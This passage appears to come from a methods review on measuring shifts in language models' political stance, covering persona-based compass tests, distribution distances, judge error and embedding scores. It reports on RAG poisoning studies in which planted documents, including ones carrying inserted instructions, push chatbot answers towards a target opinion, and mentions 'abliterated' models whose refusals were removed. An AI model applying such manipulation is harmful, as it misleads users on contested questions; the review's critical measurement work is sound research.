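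Something like this seems to have happened in one of their tests, which added a note telling models to accept the premise of each statement. In a chat format, the note moved all 12 model variants towards the authoritarian end, by 0.59 to 3.12 points. Without a persona, agreement rose by an average of 1.32 steps for a statement about racial superiority, 1.22 for one about the advantages of a one-party state, and 1.20 for one about the accuracy of astrology. The astrology result is hard to see as a change of ideology. A study can check for this problem by computing the shift separately for statements where agreement moves the score in one direction and statements where it moves the score in the other.

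### Seven models and 200,000 personas

Bernardelle and colleagues had seven models answer the test as each of 200,000 synthetic personas, such as a Sri Lankan athletics coach. The models then answered it twice more, with "left leaning libertarian" and then "right leaning authoritarian" inserted into every persona, for a total of about 260 million answers. The models ran at temperature zero, and the software restricted them to the four permitted answers, so they couldn't refuse.

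The table gives the mean shift from the unlabelled personas, with positive numbers meaning right or authoritarian. (A name ending in 7B denotes a model with about seven billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts.)

| Model | Left-libertarian label, economic | Left-libertarian label, social | Right-authoritarian label, economic | Right-authoritarian label, social |
|---|---|---|---|---|
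| Mistral-7B | +0.68 | −1.25 | +1.42 | +2.66 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | −0.74 | −0.95 | +4.52 | +3.71 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | +2.83 | −0.40 | +1.59 | +1.36 |
| Zephyr-7B | +1.12 | −1.09 | +1.82 | +1.83 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | −1.02 | −1.90 | +4.67 | +7.18 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | −0.90 | −1.89 | +5.20 | +6.87 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | −1.77 | −2.35 | +5.55 | +6.88 |

The right-authoritarian label moved every model in the intended direction and had a larger effect than the left-libertarian label in 13 of the 14 comparisons. This may be partly because most of the models' baseline answers already lay in the left-libertarian quarter of the map, leaving more room to move the other way. The left-libertarian label moved all seven models towards the libertarian end, but it also moved three of the four small ones to the economic right. The study doesn't establish why. One speculative explanation is that the small models followed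 the common American use of "libertarian" for people who favour free markets. A small check with GPT-5.1 and 100 personas showed shifts in the intended directions, again larger for the right-authoritarian label.

The Wilcoxon signed-rank test is of little help with 200,000 personas. If all $n$ personas shift in the same direction, its statistic $z$ reaches its maximum magnitude, about $\sqrt{3n/4}$, or 387.3 here. Several of the study's values reach this maximum. Even the smallest in magnitude, for Mistral-7B's economic shift of 0.68 points, is 214.82, so all 28 shifts are highly significant. All 28 values also have a minus sign, whichever way the model moved, so they don't show the direction of the shift. Bernardelle and colleagues treat the test as a supplementary check and base their interpretation mainly on the size and spread of the shifts.

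Cohen's $d$ varies more, but it ranks the models differently from the shift in points. Qwen2.5-7B's economic shift of 2.83 points has a $d$ of 3.94, while Llama-3.1-8B's shift of 4.52 points has a $d$ of 2.99. The study divides each shift by the pooled standard deviation of positions in the two conditions, about 0.7 points for Qwen2.5-7B and 1.5 for Llama-3.1-8B. Qwen2.5-7B's answers vary less from persona to persona, so the same shift in points gives it a larger $d$.

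The 95% confidence intervals for $d$ extend only about 0.01 to either side, because each persona counts as one observation and there are so many personas. Only about 18 statements affect the economic axis, and the intervals don't measure how the result might vary with other political questions.

Breaking results down by statement is useful because a change in a coordinate that comes from a few questions can easily look like a general change of ideology. When Bernardelle and colleagues grouped the unlabelled personas by theme, those connected with history tended to produce answers further to the left, and those connected with business further to the right. The differences came mostly from a small number of statements about economics, such as whether land should be a commodity.

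### Comparing whole distributions of answers

A coordinate can also stay the same while the answers spread out. To detect this, a researcher can ask a question many times in each condition and compare how often each answer appears. This kind of comparison goes back to *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues, 2023), which introduced OpinionQA, a set of 1,498 questions on US public opinion, and compared models' answers with those of people in opinion surveys. Gurgurov and colleagues summarise the results as showing that models leaned conservative before training on human feedback and moved left after it. To measure a shift, a researcher can compare a model's answers with its own baseline answers instead of the public's.

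*Total variation* is half the sum of the absolute differences between the shares,

$$TV=\tfrac12\sum_k|p_k-q_k|,$$

where $p_k$ and $q_k$ are the shares of option $k$ in the baseline and altered conditions. It equals the share of answers that would have to change to turn one distribution into the other. *Wasserstein distance* also counts how many steps each answer would have to move. For options in a fixed order, it is the sum of the differences between the cumulative shares:

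$$W=\sum_k|P_k-Q_k|,$$

where $P_k$ and $Q_k$ are the shares of answers at option $k$ or below. The next table applies both to an invented item with five options.

| Condition | Strongly disagree | Disagree | Neutral | Agree | Strongly agree | Total variation | Wasserstein distance | Mean signed shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.10 | | | |
| Milder opposition | 0 | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.30 | +0.30 |
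| Reversal | 0 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 1.20 | +1.20 |
| Polarization | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0 |

In the milder-opposition row, 30% of the answers move from "strongly disagree" to "disagree", while in the reversal row the same 30% move to "strongly agree". Total variation is 0.30 in both cases because the formula doesn't use the order of the options. The Wasserstein distance is the sum of the absolute differences between the cumulative shares. For the reversal, these shares are 0.30, 0.60, 0.80 and 0.90 at baseline and 0, 0.30, 0.50 and 0.60 afterwards. They differ by 0.30 at each of the four points, so the distance is 1.20. This measure assumes that all steps are equally large, so moving from "disagree" to "neutral" counts as much as moving from "strongly disagree" to "disagree".

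When all the movement is in one direction, Wasserstein distance equals the size of the mean signed shift. It adds information in cases like the polarization row, where answers move outwards in both directions and the mean doesn't change.

Neither distance can be negative, so both have a noise floor, an average value above zero that comes from sampling alone. With the baseline distribution above and ten answers per run, the total variation between two baseline runs would average about 0.33, more than the 0.30 for the complete reversal. With 100 answers per run, it would average about 0.11. When Debevc and colleagues run the model themselves, they avoid this sampling noise by reading off the probability that the model gives to each option.

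Bernardelle and colleagues divide the two-dimensional map into squares and compare the share of personas in each using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 for identical distributions and at most 1. As with total variation, a persona that moves to a neighbouring square counts as much as one that crosses the map, so it makes sense that they also report the distance between the average positions.

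### How much the baseline moves on its own

Bernardelle and colleagues repeated their baseline with 20,000 personas, using three other wordings of the instructions. Rewording moved Mistral-7B's average social position by 1.51 points, more than the 1.25-point effect of the left-libertarian label. It moved Qwen2.5-72B's average by only 0.31 points, compared with 2.35 and 6.88 for the two labels. The label's effect on Mistral-7B may still be real, because the instructions were the same with and without the label, but the study tested the labels with only one wording.

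A more thorough approach averages the baseline over many ways of asking. Debevc and colleagues tested eight models from the Gemma 3 and Qwen 3 families, with and without personas. For each persona, they sampled 300 of the 134,400 possible combinations of language, instructions, answer order and similar choices. Changing the language often moved a coordinate by 0.5 to 0.8 points. A strong persona had a much larger effect. Gemma 3 12B went from −2.73 on the economic axis to +6.94 as a supporter of laissez-faire and to −7.42 as a Marxist. But the language effect would be a serious problem for a study of a subtler change that moves a model by half a point. Such a study should probably use the same sample of combinations with and without the change.

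Their results also suggest caution in interpreting small shifts. The smallest model, Gemma 3 1B, stayed close to the centre of the map with every persona. To check whether its answers were moderate or just guesses, they counted how often its most probable answer to a statement pointed in the expected direction. The share was 0.50 for every persona on both axes, as expected by chance. For Gemma 3 27B without a persona, about 0.70 of the answers pointed in the left-libertarian direction. A small shift in a model that hardly responds to the content of the statements is not evidence that the alteration was harmless, because such a model can't show much of a shift.

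A coordinate can also move towards the centre because the answers became milder or because some of them changed sides, and it doesn't show which. When Debevc and colleagues told Gemma 3 27B to answer as a centrist, the share of "strongly" answers on economic statements fell from 0.61 to 0.21, while the share pointing left fell only from 0.71 to 0.64. The model's answers mostly stayed on the same side but became milder.

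Gurgurov and colleagues tested seven models in 14 languages with 11 prompt wordings. In most languages the larger models were further towards the libertarian left, and English answers were among the most left-libertarian. For Aya-Expanse-32B, 53 of the 91 language pairs differed significantly on the social axis and 44 on the economic axis. Gurgurov and colleagues suggest that larger models develop more distinct ideological representations for each language. Debevc and colleagues are more sceptical, because in their data changing the language moved the coordinates but usually left the personas in the same positions relative to each other. They attribute the differences to measurement drift, caused by translation among other things. Neither study settles whether a model's political stance differs between languages.

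In the same 14-language study, Gurgurov and colleagues also shifted the stance of Llama-3.1-8B by changing the output of its attention heads, the components that pass information between the words of a text. They found the heads that best distinguished liberal from conservative texts and pushed the output of 256 of them towards one side while the model answered the test. The average position moved in the intended direction in English, and the method also worked in Turkish, Romanian, Slovenian and French. But pushing the Turkish answers towards the liberal side raised the average number of unusable answers from 0.6 to 32.8 out of 62. The coordinates before and after therefore reflect different sets of statements, which could explain part of the shift.

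### Whether forced choices predict free answers

In *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?* (2024), Röttger and colleagues object that people rarely ask a chatbot to choose between "agree" and "strongly agree". According to a summary by Gurgurov and colleagues, the paper compared multiple-choice and open-ended prompts for Mistral-7B and GPT-3.5. The open-ended answers were more right-leaning and libertarian, while the multiple-choice format often led to neutral answers or refusals. If this holds generally, a model's position on the political compass, measured with fixed options, is a poor guide to the stance of the answers users will read.

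Bernardelle and colleagues accept that forced choices limit what they can conclude, but point out that the same constraint applies to every model, persona and condition. This is a reasonable defence for measuring shifts, since a constant effect of the format cancels out when answers are compared with the baseline. The defence fails if the alteration being tested affects forced choices and open-ended answers differently, for example because a model hedges more when it can explain itself.

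The answer format affects the measured stance. In the chat version of their test, Debevc and colleagues let models write an answer and then choose the matching option. With ordinary chat, positions were 0.65 points further left and 0.72 points more libertarian than with direct multiple choice, though the uncertainty across models was large enough that there may be no difference. When Qwen models wrote out their reasoning before answering, the differences were 1.91 and 1.54 points. These comparisons use only 12 matching prompts per model, so the exact numbers may not replicate. Still, a researcher who measured the baseline in one format and the altered condition in the other could easily find a shift of a point or two that the alteration did not cause.

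*Framing the Narrative* gives better evidence on whether shifts carry over between formats, because it applies the same kinds of change in both. It covers ten models and ten topics in the United States, the United Kingdom and Australia, and scores stances on a five-point scale. One treatment swaps contested terms, such as "undocumented migrants" and "illegal immigrants", without changing the underlying question. Another builds a premise that favours one side into the question.

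The design separates directional change from arbitrary sensitivity to wording. If a model reacted to wording arbitrarily, the version favouring one side would score higher about as often as lower, and the average signed difference would be close to zero. The average difference was positive for every model, with both treatments and in both formats. Of these 40 differences, 38 remained significant when the analysis accounted for the grouping of questions by topic. The average was 0.74 points for contested terms and 1.14 for premises.

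The multiple-choice result for premises is weaker evidence than it looks. Models rated how much they agreed with separate statements from each side, and the scoring reversed the scale for one side. A model that strongly agreed with everything would therefore get the highest score on one set and the lowest on the other, which would look like a perfect tendency to follow the user. The paper describes this result as a difference in agreement, not purely as a change in stance on policy, for this reason. The results for contested terms are less vulnerable to this problem because the two versions ask the same question.

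Positions in the two formats agreed only moderately. For the seven open-weight models, the correlation between multiple-choice and free-text scores was 0.58, and the two scores were on the same side of the scale in 70.6% of cases. This supports Röttger and colleagues' objection as it applies to positions. The shifts went in the same direction in both formats for all ten models, which supports the case for paired comparison, but their sizes differed. Contested terms had a larger effect in multiple choice for nine of the ten models, while premises had a larger effect in free text for eight. A fixed questionnaire therefore seems to be decent evidence of the direction of a shift but poor evidence of its size.

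These results also make it doubtful that a model has one baseline stance. Swapping contested terms reversed the side that the seven models took in 16.9% of pairs, or 24.0% when only multiple choice was counted. For three commercial models the overall figure was 4.2%, although GPT-6 Luna reached 20.9% with multiple choice. Describing the user in the prompt as liberal instead of conservative moved stances by 0.61 points (Claude Haiku 5.5) to 1.48 points (Qwen 3.6 27B), while the user's race, gender, age and education had small effects.

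*Framing the Narrative* uses questions from national election surveys as its baseline, and calls them the closest available approximation to a neutral one. To measure the effect of another alteration, such as a new system prompt, a researcher could add the two slanted wordings and compute the shift for each of the three. A similar shift with all three wordings would be good evidence that the alteration changed the model's stance. If the answers instead shifted towards whichever side the wording favoured, the alteration would have made the model more inclined to agree with the person asking. A single neutral questionnaire would probably miss that effect.

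## Stance scores given to free-text answers

A questionnaire with fixed options can show which way a model's stance has moved, but many studies score written answers instead because those are what users read. A judge labels each answer 0 if it opposes a proposition, 1 if it is neutral and 2 if it supports it, and the researcher compares the labels from the baseline and altered conditions. This is practical for thousands of answers, but the result depends heavily on how the researcher combines the labels into one figure and on the judge's mistakes.

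### From an answer to a label

Gong and colleagues used this procedure in *Topic-FlipRAG*, their study of planted documents. They took more than 80 topics from ProCon.org, a website that sets out arguments for and against public proposals, and had GPT-4o write 40 questions per topic that a user might ask. They removed near-duplicate questions, and a RAG system answered each remaining one from three retrieved passages. A much larger model, Qwen2.5-72B, then labelled the answers.

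The judge needs a fixed proposition because many questions don't contain one. Under the topic "Is Binge-Watching Good for You?", one question was "Binge-watching: addictive or relaxing?" The answer "relaxing" counts as support only if the proposition is that binge-watching is good for you.

Scoring stance is harder when the questions stray from the topic. *DiscourseFlip* (Gong, Chen and colleagues, 2026) has an average of 146 questions about related subjects for each of its 40 main topics. In one example, the main topic is whether AI shares are in a bubble, and a related subject is Microsoft's shares. A pessimistic answer about Microsoft supports the claim that there is a bubble but opposes buying the shares, so it could reasonably get a 2 or a 0.

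Stance also differs from tone. An answer that condemns cruelty on farms may sound negative throughout and still support the proposition that people should become vegetarian. In *Topic-FlipRAG*, Gong and colleagues used a separate sentiment classifier to measure the tone of documents.

### Two measures called average stance variation

In *Topic-FlipRAG*, *average stance variation* (ASV) is the mean absolute shift,

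$$\mathrm{ASV}=\frac1n\sum_i|s_i'-s_i|,$$

where $s_i$ and $s_i'$ are the labels of the baseline and altered answers to question $i$. It can range from 0 to 2. With Qwen2.5 writing the answers, the ASV was 0.49 whether the planted documents supported or opposed the proposition. In what Gong and colleagues call the clean state, with nothing planted, it was 0.24.

They therefore also report an adjusted value:

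$$\Delta\mathrm{ASV}=\mathrm{ASV}-\mathrm{ASV}_{\text{clean}}.$$

This gives 0.25 (0.26 in one place in their text), so nearly half of the raw figure appears with no attack. For the weakest of the older attacks they tested for comparison, the raw ASV was 0.28 and only 0.04 remained.

The adjustment also affects comparisons between subjects. With Llama 3.1 and documents that opposed the proposition, the raw ASV was 0.64 for society and culture, about twice the 0.30 for education. Subtracting the clean values of 0.27 and 0.18 gives adjusted values of 0.37 and 0.12, so the ratio rises to about three.

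The researchers describe the clean value only as "calculated without adversarial manipulation", so it isn't clear how they obtained it. An absolute difference needs two sets of labels, so they most likely asked the questions twice with nothing planted, which would make the clean value a noise floor. Some variation is expected because the system ran at temperature 1.0. On this reading, between 12% (if all the changes were two steps) and 24% (if all were one step) of the answers changed label by chance.

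The results tables partly support this reading. They list separate clean values for supporting and opposing targets, although nobody is pushing the answers either way in the clean state. The two values differ by up to 0.03 within a subject area, as one would expect from repeated runs. But Gong and colleagues also say that the adjustment addresses the "natural variability of controversial topics", which could mean variation between questions on a topic. In that case, the subtraction would remove too much.

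Subtracting even a proper noise floor from an absolute shift understates the real effect, as explained earlier, so 0.25 is probably too low. Neither version of the measure shows the direction of the shift. The main evidence about direction is an illustration with the binge-watching questions, where a mix of answers became mostly supportive or mostly opposed, depending on the target.

In *DiscourseFlip*, ASV is a signed measure:

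$$\mathrm{ASV}=\frac1n\sum_i t\,(s_i'-s_i),$$

where $t$ is +1 if the attack aims at support and −1 if it aims at opposition. Answers that move away from the target now count as negative and cancel out movement towards it. The two papers share most of their authors, so it would be easy to compare their ASVs without noticing the change.

### Counting the answers that moved

*DiscourseFlip* also reports *coverage*, the share of answers whose score moved towards the target. A third figure, called "reach" here, is the share of questions for which the five retrieved passages included at least one planted document. The table shows the results for Llama 3.1 with the Qwen-Embedding retriever, when the target was support. The first three rows show older attacks that the researchers adapted for comparison.

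| Attack | Reach | Coverage | Signed ASV |
|---|---|---|---|
| PoisonedRAG | 0.80% | 4.48% | 0.48% |
| Topic-FlipRAG | 0.74% | 4.52% | 0.07% |
| Unic-RAG | 1.97% | 7.27% | 0.70% |
| DiscourseFlip | 16.33% | 12.12% | 5.79% |

PoisonedRAG's planted text reached about 47 of the 5,843 test questions, but about 262 answers moved towards the target. Even if the answers to all 47 moved, at least 215 of the 262 (82%) moved without planted text in the prompt. For those questions, the prompt should have contained the same passages as in the baseline condition. The system also ran at temperature zero, so the likely causes are the rounding effects described earlier and variation in the judge.

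The signed ASV is consistent with this. Gong and colleagues report it as 0.48% without explaining the unit. If that means 0.0048 points on the 0–2 scale, the net movement towards the target was about half a step per 100 answers. Answers moved at least 4.48 steps per 100 towards the target, so they must also have moved at least 4.0 steps per 100 away from it. If the figure is a percentage of the full width of the scale, they moved at least 3.5 steps per 100 away. Either way, most of the movement cancelled out, as we would expect from random variation.

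The paper doesn't report a comparison between two clean runs, but the weak attacks are a rough substitute. At least 3.7% of all answers in the PoisonedRAG row moved towards the target without planted text, as did at least 5.3% in the Unic-RAG row. If 4% to 5.5% of the unreached answers move by chance, they account for 3.3 to 4.6 points of DiscourseFlip's 12.12% coverage. The remaining 7.5 to 8.8 points would mean that the planted text moved about half of the answers it reached. That is a strong effect, but coverage overstates how many answers the planted text moved. When the target was opposition, coverage was even slightly higher than reach, at 13.66% against 13.42%.

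Reporting coverage separately for reached and unreached questions would give a better estimate. It might also help explain why coverage for political topics is 27.69% in one table and 52.61% in another, even though reach is 33.41% in both. The two tables may be based on different sets of questions.

Measures built on coverage inherit the same noise. The *discourse leverage index* in the same paper is meant to show how much an attack achieves per planted document:

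$$\mathrm{DLI}=\max(0,\,1-e^{1-r}),$$

where $r$ is the number of answers that moved divided by the number of planted documents. With another retriever, called BGE, PoisonedRAG's coverage was 8.51%, or about 497 answers. The attack used ten documents per topic, or 400 in all, so $r$ is 1.24 and the index is about 21.5%. If 4% of the unreached answers moved by chance, removing them leaves fewer than 300 answers, and the index falls to zero.

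### FlippedRAG and its 50% figure

*FlippedRAG* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested 30 contested questions. Its *opinion manipulation success rate* is the share of answers that end up closer to the target, the same measure as coverage. An answer that only moves from neutral to support still counts. Across four retrievers and three answering models, the rate ranged from 30% to 57%, and the signed ASV from 0.23 to 0.70.

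Chen and colleagues also measured the noise directly by querying the clean system twice. The success rate between the two clean runs was 6.7% for two models and 10% for the third, and the signed ASV was between −0.03 and +0.07. They conclude that chance fluctuations are small compared with the attack's effect. This seems right for the stronger results, but the noise level is uncertain. A rate of 6.7% is two answers out of 30, which is compatible with a long-run rate anywhere from about 1% to 22%. Elsewhere in the paper, the success rate for what appears to be the same attack is 53.33% in one table and 63.33% in another, a difference of three answers, although the retrieval figures are identical.

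Comparing the success rate with the signed ASV can reveal movement away from the target. In one setting, the success rate was 46.66%, or 14 answers, for both Mixtral and Vicuna, but their signed ASVs were 0.40 and 0.60. Mixtral's answers moved a net 12 steps towards the target. Since 14 of them each moved at least one step towards it, others must have moved at least two steps away in total. This movement was greater for one of the comparison attacks, which inserted instructions into documents. When it aimed for support, its success rate was 26.67%, or eight answers, but its ASV was only 0.03, so it had almost no net effect. The other answers must have moved at least seven steps away in total.

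*FlippedRAG* claims in its abstract "a 50% directional shift in the opinion polarity" across four subject areas. This probably refers to the signed ASV, because the 24 values in the table for the four areas average 0.50. A shift of 0.50 is half a step on the scale from 0 to 2, or a quarter of its range. It does not mean that half of the answers changed sides. The average success rate in the same table is 44%, and that includes moves to and from neutral. The percentages for individual areas are also rough. Those for society are multiples of one sixth, so that area apparently has only six questions.

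The baseline limits how high a success rate can be. If 12 of 30 answers already support the proposition, an attack that aims for support can succeed on at most 60% of the answers. Two models with different baselines could therefore have different success rates even if they are equally easy to influence. Dividing the number of successes by the number of answers that had room to move would make the comparison fairer, though answers that start neutral can still move only one step.

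### Shifts from fine-tuning and from examples in the prompt

Planted documents affect only the answers to questions that retrieve them, whereas fine-tuning can affect every answer, including those on subjects the training data never mentioned. Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat (2026), in *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*, cite a 2024 study by a different Chen et al. that found this effect with openly political training data. They tested whether milder material has the same effect. They fine-tuned versions of GPT-4.1 on 200 economics questions whose answers, written in dry academic prose, leaned right, leaned left or were balanced. They trained other versions on musical taste, office policy or practical finance.

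The researchers evaluated the models on 500 prompts on subjects from criminal justice to technology habits. A judge gave each answer a lean score, and the shift for prompt $p$ on dimension $k$ (such as social values) was

$$\Delta_k(p)=\bar s_k(p,\text{fine-tuned})-\bar s_k(p,\text{base}),$$

where each $\bar s_k$ is an average over repeated answers. Positive values mean a shift to the left. *Breadth* is the range of subject categories in which the average shift differs significantly from zero.

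Fine-tuning on right-leaning economics answers moved the model's answers to the right in most categories, and fine-tuning on left-leaning ones moved them to the left. The shifts were largest on ideological subjects but also appeared on everyday ones such as holiday planning and food. Answers to control questions, on topics such as jigsaw puzzles, barely moved, so it is unlikely that fine-tuning on arbitrary data would have produced the same pattern. Accuracy on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, stayed within one percentage point of the baseline, so the training had not simply damaged the model. The effect also appeared in Gemma-3, a model from another developer.

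With more prompts, smaller shifts become statistically significant, so the same fine-tuned model would appear to have more breadth. Graham and colleagues also point out that they chose the categories by hand, so they could only find shifts they had thought to look for.

The choice of baseline also matters here. The models trained on balanced economics answers were to the right of the original GPT-4.1. Graham and colleagues suggest that even balanced material about economics has right-wing associations relative to the base model. Part of the shift in the right-leaning models may therefore come from training on economics answers, rather than from their slant. Subtracting the balanced model's score instead of the original model's would isolate the effect of the slant, making the rightward shifts smaller and the leftward ones larger.

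*Amplification* is how much further fine-tuning shifts a model's stance than showing it some of the same examples in its prompt. To measure the effect of prompting, the researchers put five question-and-answer pairs from the training set into the original model's system prompt, told it to answer in the same way, and averaged the shift over five random selections. The examples moved the model in the same direction as fine-tuning did, but not as far. Both shifts are measured from the same base model, so its score cancels out and amplification is the difference between the fine-tuned and prompted models' scores. This difference may not be due to training itself, because the fine-tuned model was trained on all 200 examples four times, while the prompted model was given only five.

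Some of the measurements scored how extreme an answer was, but not whether it leaned left or right. GPT-4.1 rated answers from 0 to 1 on two sets of 85 prompts, one inviting hard-right views and the other hard-left views. The original model scored 0.09 on the right-wing set and 0.11 on the left-wing set. The model trained on right-leaning economics scored 0.28 and 0.31, a similar rise on both. It may have given right-wing answers to the left-wing prompts or become more willing to go along with any leading question, and the score doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

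Eight open questions of the form "What do you think about [group]?" are better evidence because they don't suggest an answer. The same model's answers to these questions contained extreme views 28% of the time, while the original model's never did. For a model trained on the musical tastes of a conservative country fan, 51% of answers contained extreme views.

Graham and colleagues also repeated the breadth test without a judge. The models chose between options A and B, and a program read the letter. The pattern across categories was the same. Forced choices have the weaknesses described in the previous section, but they remove the risk of a judge misreading prose. Because the two methods have different weaknesses, their agreement makes the direction of the shift fairly secure.

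### What a judge's errors do to a shift

Suppose a judge decides only whether an answer supports a proposition. It misses a share $a$ of the supporting answers and wrongly counts a share $b$ of the others as supporting. If the true share of supporting answers is $p$, the judge on average reports

$$q=b+(1-a-b)\,p.$$

If its error rates are the same in both conditions, the measured shift is

$$q'-q=(1-a-b)(p'-p).$$

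If the scorer misclassifies 10% of the answers on each side, the measured shift is 0.8 times the true shift. A true rise in support from 40% to 60% then appears as a rise from 42% to 58%.

This holds even if the errors aren't balanced. A judge with a political lean might miss 20% of the supporting answers and never make the opposite mistake, and the factor would still be 0.8. With two labels, a constant lean therefore shrinks the measured shift but can't create one, and it can reverse one only if the two error rates add up to more than 100%.

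With three labels, a judge's constant lean can distort a comparison between directions. Suppose a judge labels half of all neutral answers as supporting and makes no other errors. Neutral answers then score 1.5 on average, so a real move from neutral to opposing registers as 1.5 points and one from neutral to supporting as 0.5. If the baseline answers are neutral, an attack that works equally well in both directions will seem three times as effective at producing opposition as support. In *DiscourseFlip*, the signed ASV with Llama 3.1 and BGE was 25.64% for opposing targets and 16.68% for supporting ones. A similar lean in the judge could explain some of that gap, but so could a baseline with more room to move towards opposition.

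Errors that differ between conditions are worse because, as noted earlier, they can create a shift where none exists. Suppose half of the answers support the proposition in both conditions. In the baseline condition the judge makes 10% errors on both sides and reports 50% support. The alteration makes the answers more formal, and the judge now mistakes 20% of the other answers for supporting ones. It reports

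$$0.2+(1-0.1-0.2)\times0.5=0.55,$$

a shift of five points with no change of stance. Fine-tuning in particular often changes the style of the answers. In the study by Graham and colleagues, models trained on answers in a chatty assistant's tone showed weaker shifts than those trained on academic prose with the same content. The difference may be real, but a judge that reads academic prose as more committed would produce the same pattern.

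Random errors also add to absolute measures. Suppose a judge misplaces one answer in ten by one step, and its errors on the two answers to a question are unrelated. Even if the stance has not changed, the labels will differ about 18% of the time, giving an ASV of at least 0.18. Errors of this size could account for most of the clean value of 0.24 in *Topic-FlipRAG*. Having the judge label the same answers twice would show how much of the variation comes from its inconsistency, but would not reveal errors that a consistent judge makes whenever the wording of an answer changes.

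### Refusals and balanced answers

The three-label scale has no label for refusals. Counting them as neutral can look like a change of stance, while leaving them out can hide a change in behaviour. Suppose a model supports a proposition in all 100 baseline answers, but in the altered condition it refuses 30 times and supports the proposition in the other 70 answers. Counting the refusals as neutral lowers the average from 2 to 1.7, the same fall as if 15 answers had switched from support to opposition. Leaving them out gives a shift of zero.

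Nobody knows what the model would have said in those 30 answers, but a researcher can calculate both extremes. Counting all the refusals as opposition gives an average of 1.4 and counting them all as support gives 2, so the shift lies between −0.6 and 0. When refusals are rare, this range is narrow and how they are counted hardly matters.

Another option is to test models that seldom refuse. *DiscourseFlip* cites "abliterated" versions of Llama 3.1 and Qwen3, which have been modified to suppress refusals. The system's instructions also told the model to treat the retrieved text as "the absolute truth". Both choices make the effect of the documents easier to measure, but the answers of an ordinary chatbot that sometimes refuses, or that relies partly on its training, might well shift less.

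Stance labels can also miss shifts between roughly balanced answers. The neutral label, 1, covers an answer that gives each side equal space, and it may also cover one that gives 60% of its space to supporters and 40% to opponents. If those proportions reverse, the label can stay at 1, making the measured shift zero. A scale with more steps would register this change if the judge used the steps consistently, but otherwise the extra steps would mostly add noise.

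### Checking the judge against human readers

*Topic-FlipRAG* and *FlippedRAG* justify using Qwen2.5-72B as the judge by its large size. Neither *Topic-FlipRAG* nor *DiscourseFlip* reports how often the judge agreed with human readers. In both studies, the judge also belongs to the same family as one of the models it judged. This doesn't make the results wrong, and a bias shared by the judge and the model may be constant across conditions, but the labelling is worth repeating with a judge from another developer.

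A check of the judge against human labels should use a random sample of answers from each condition, and the labelers should not know which condition an answer comes from. Overall agreement can be misleading. If 80% of the answers are neutral, a judge that labels everything neutral agrees with people 80% of the time but can never detect a shift. A table of the judge's labels against the human labels for each condition is more useful, because it shows the errors in each direction and whether they differ between conditions.

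For the two-label judge, the human labels also allow a correction. The estimated true share is

$$\hat p=\frac{q-b}{1-a-b},$$

calculated separately for each condition with its own error rates. In the earlier example, this turns 42% and 58% back into 40% and 60%. The correction has a cost, because dividing by 0.8 enlarges the random error by a quarter, and the error rates are themselves estimates.

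The number of human labels needed depends on the size of the shift. Suppose people label 100 non-supporting answers in each condition, and the judge wrongly counts about 10% of them as supporting. Each error rate then has a standard error of 3 percentage points, and the difference between the two rates has a standard error of about 4.2 points. If half of all answers are non-supporting, this adds an uncertainty of about 2.1 points to the measured shift before the correction. That is tolerable for a shift of 20 points but would leave a shift of 5 points in doubt.

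Checking the judge for political lean requires a different sample. Researchers can write pairs of answers that argue for opposite sides with the same structure and strength, and see whether the judge gives them mirror-image labels. They can also have the judge label the same answer twice, once with the proposition and once with its negation. The two labels should add up to 2, since an answer that supports a tax opposes abolishing it. A judge that fails the second test may give one label too often, regardless of the answer's politics. Writing half of the study's propositions in each direction would then keep this error from building up in the average.

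## Stance as a position along an axis in embedding space

A language model judge that sorts answers into three categories misses shifts within a category, and it has to read every answer. Wu and Saxena instead place each answer on a continuous scale with the polarization score (PS) introduced earlier. Computing the score requires an encoder, which is a program that turns texts into embeddings, and passages that take different sides of the question. The score is simple to calculate, but it is harder to show that it measures stance.

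### Fitting an axis to one question

Wu and Saxena had a language model write eight *anchor passages* with different viewpoints for each question. The encoder gives each passage an embedding, which we can picture as a point in space. If the passages differ mainly in the side they take, the points will spread out mainly in one direction, with supporters towards one end and opponents towards the other. *Principal component analysis* (PCA) finds the direction in which the points are most spread out, known as the first principal component:

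$$u=\underset{\lVert u\rVert=1}{\arg\max}\ \operatorname{Var}_j\big(u\cdot E(d_j)\big),$$

where $E(d_j)$ is the embedding of the $j$-th anchor passage and $u$ has length 1. The polarization score of any text $d$ is its position along this direction,

$$\mathrm{PS}(d)=u\cdot E(d).$$

Real embeddings have hundreds of numbers, but the calculation works the same way with two. The table shows four invented passages about stricter carbon rules and two answers from a model.

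| Text | Embedding | PS | PS minus the passages' average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passage A, strongly for | (0.68, 0.66) | 0.94 | +0.30 |
| Passage B, mildly for | (0.64, 0.38) | 0.74 | +0.10 |
| Passage C, mildly against | (0.48, 0.26) | 0.54 | −0.10 |
| Passage D, strongly against | (0.20, 0.30) | 0.34 | −0.30 |
| Baseline answer | (0.55, 0.45) | 0.71 | +0.07 |
| Altered answer | (0.40, 0.30) | 0.50 | −0.14 |

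The average of the four passages is (0.50, 0.40). The variances and the covariance of their coordinates around that average form the matrix

$$\Sigma=\begin{pmatrix}0.0356&0.0192\\0.0192&0.0244\end{pmatrix}.$$

The first principal component is the direction that $\Sigma$ stretches most without turning it. Here it is $u=(0.8,\,0.6)$, since $\Sigma u=0.05\,u$. The passages have a variance of 0.05 along this direction and 0.01 at right angles to it, so the axis accounts for five sixths of their total variance. Passage A's score on this axis is $0.8\times0.68+0.6\times0.66=0.94$.

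The answers don't affect the axis. The baseline answer scores 0.71 and the other answer 0.50, so the signed shift is −0.21. The supporting passages average 0.84 and the opposing ones 0.44, so the shift is slightly more than half the distance between the two averages.

Besides being continuous, the score requires no labeled texts, so covering a new question only takes a few more generated passages. It is also quick to compute. Wu and Saxena built a filter that computes polarization scores for the candidate passages before the model answers, and it added an average of 465 milliseconds per question. The encoder also gives the same text the same score every time, apart from rounding, whereas a judge's label may vary.

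### Absolute shifts, signed shifts and percentages

The first version of Wu and Saxena's paper, from November 2025, uses the term *epistemic bias* for the absolute difference between a text's score and that of a reference text:

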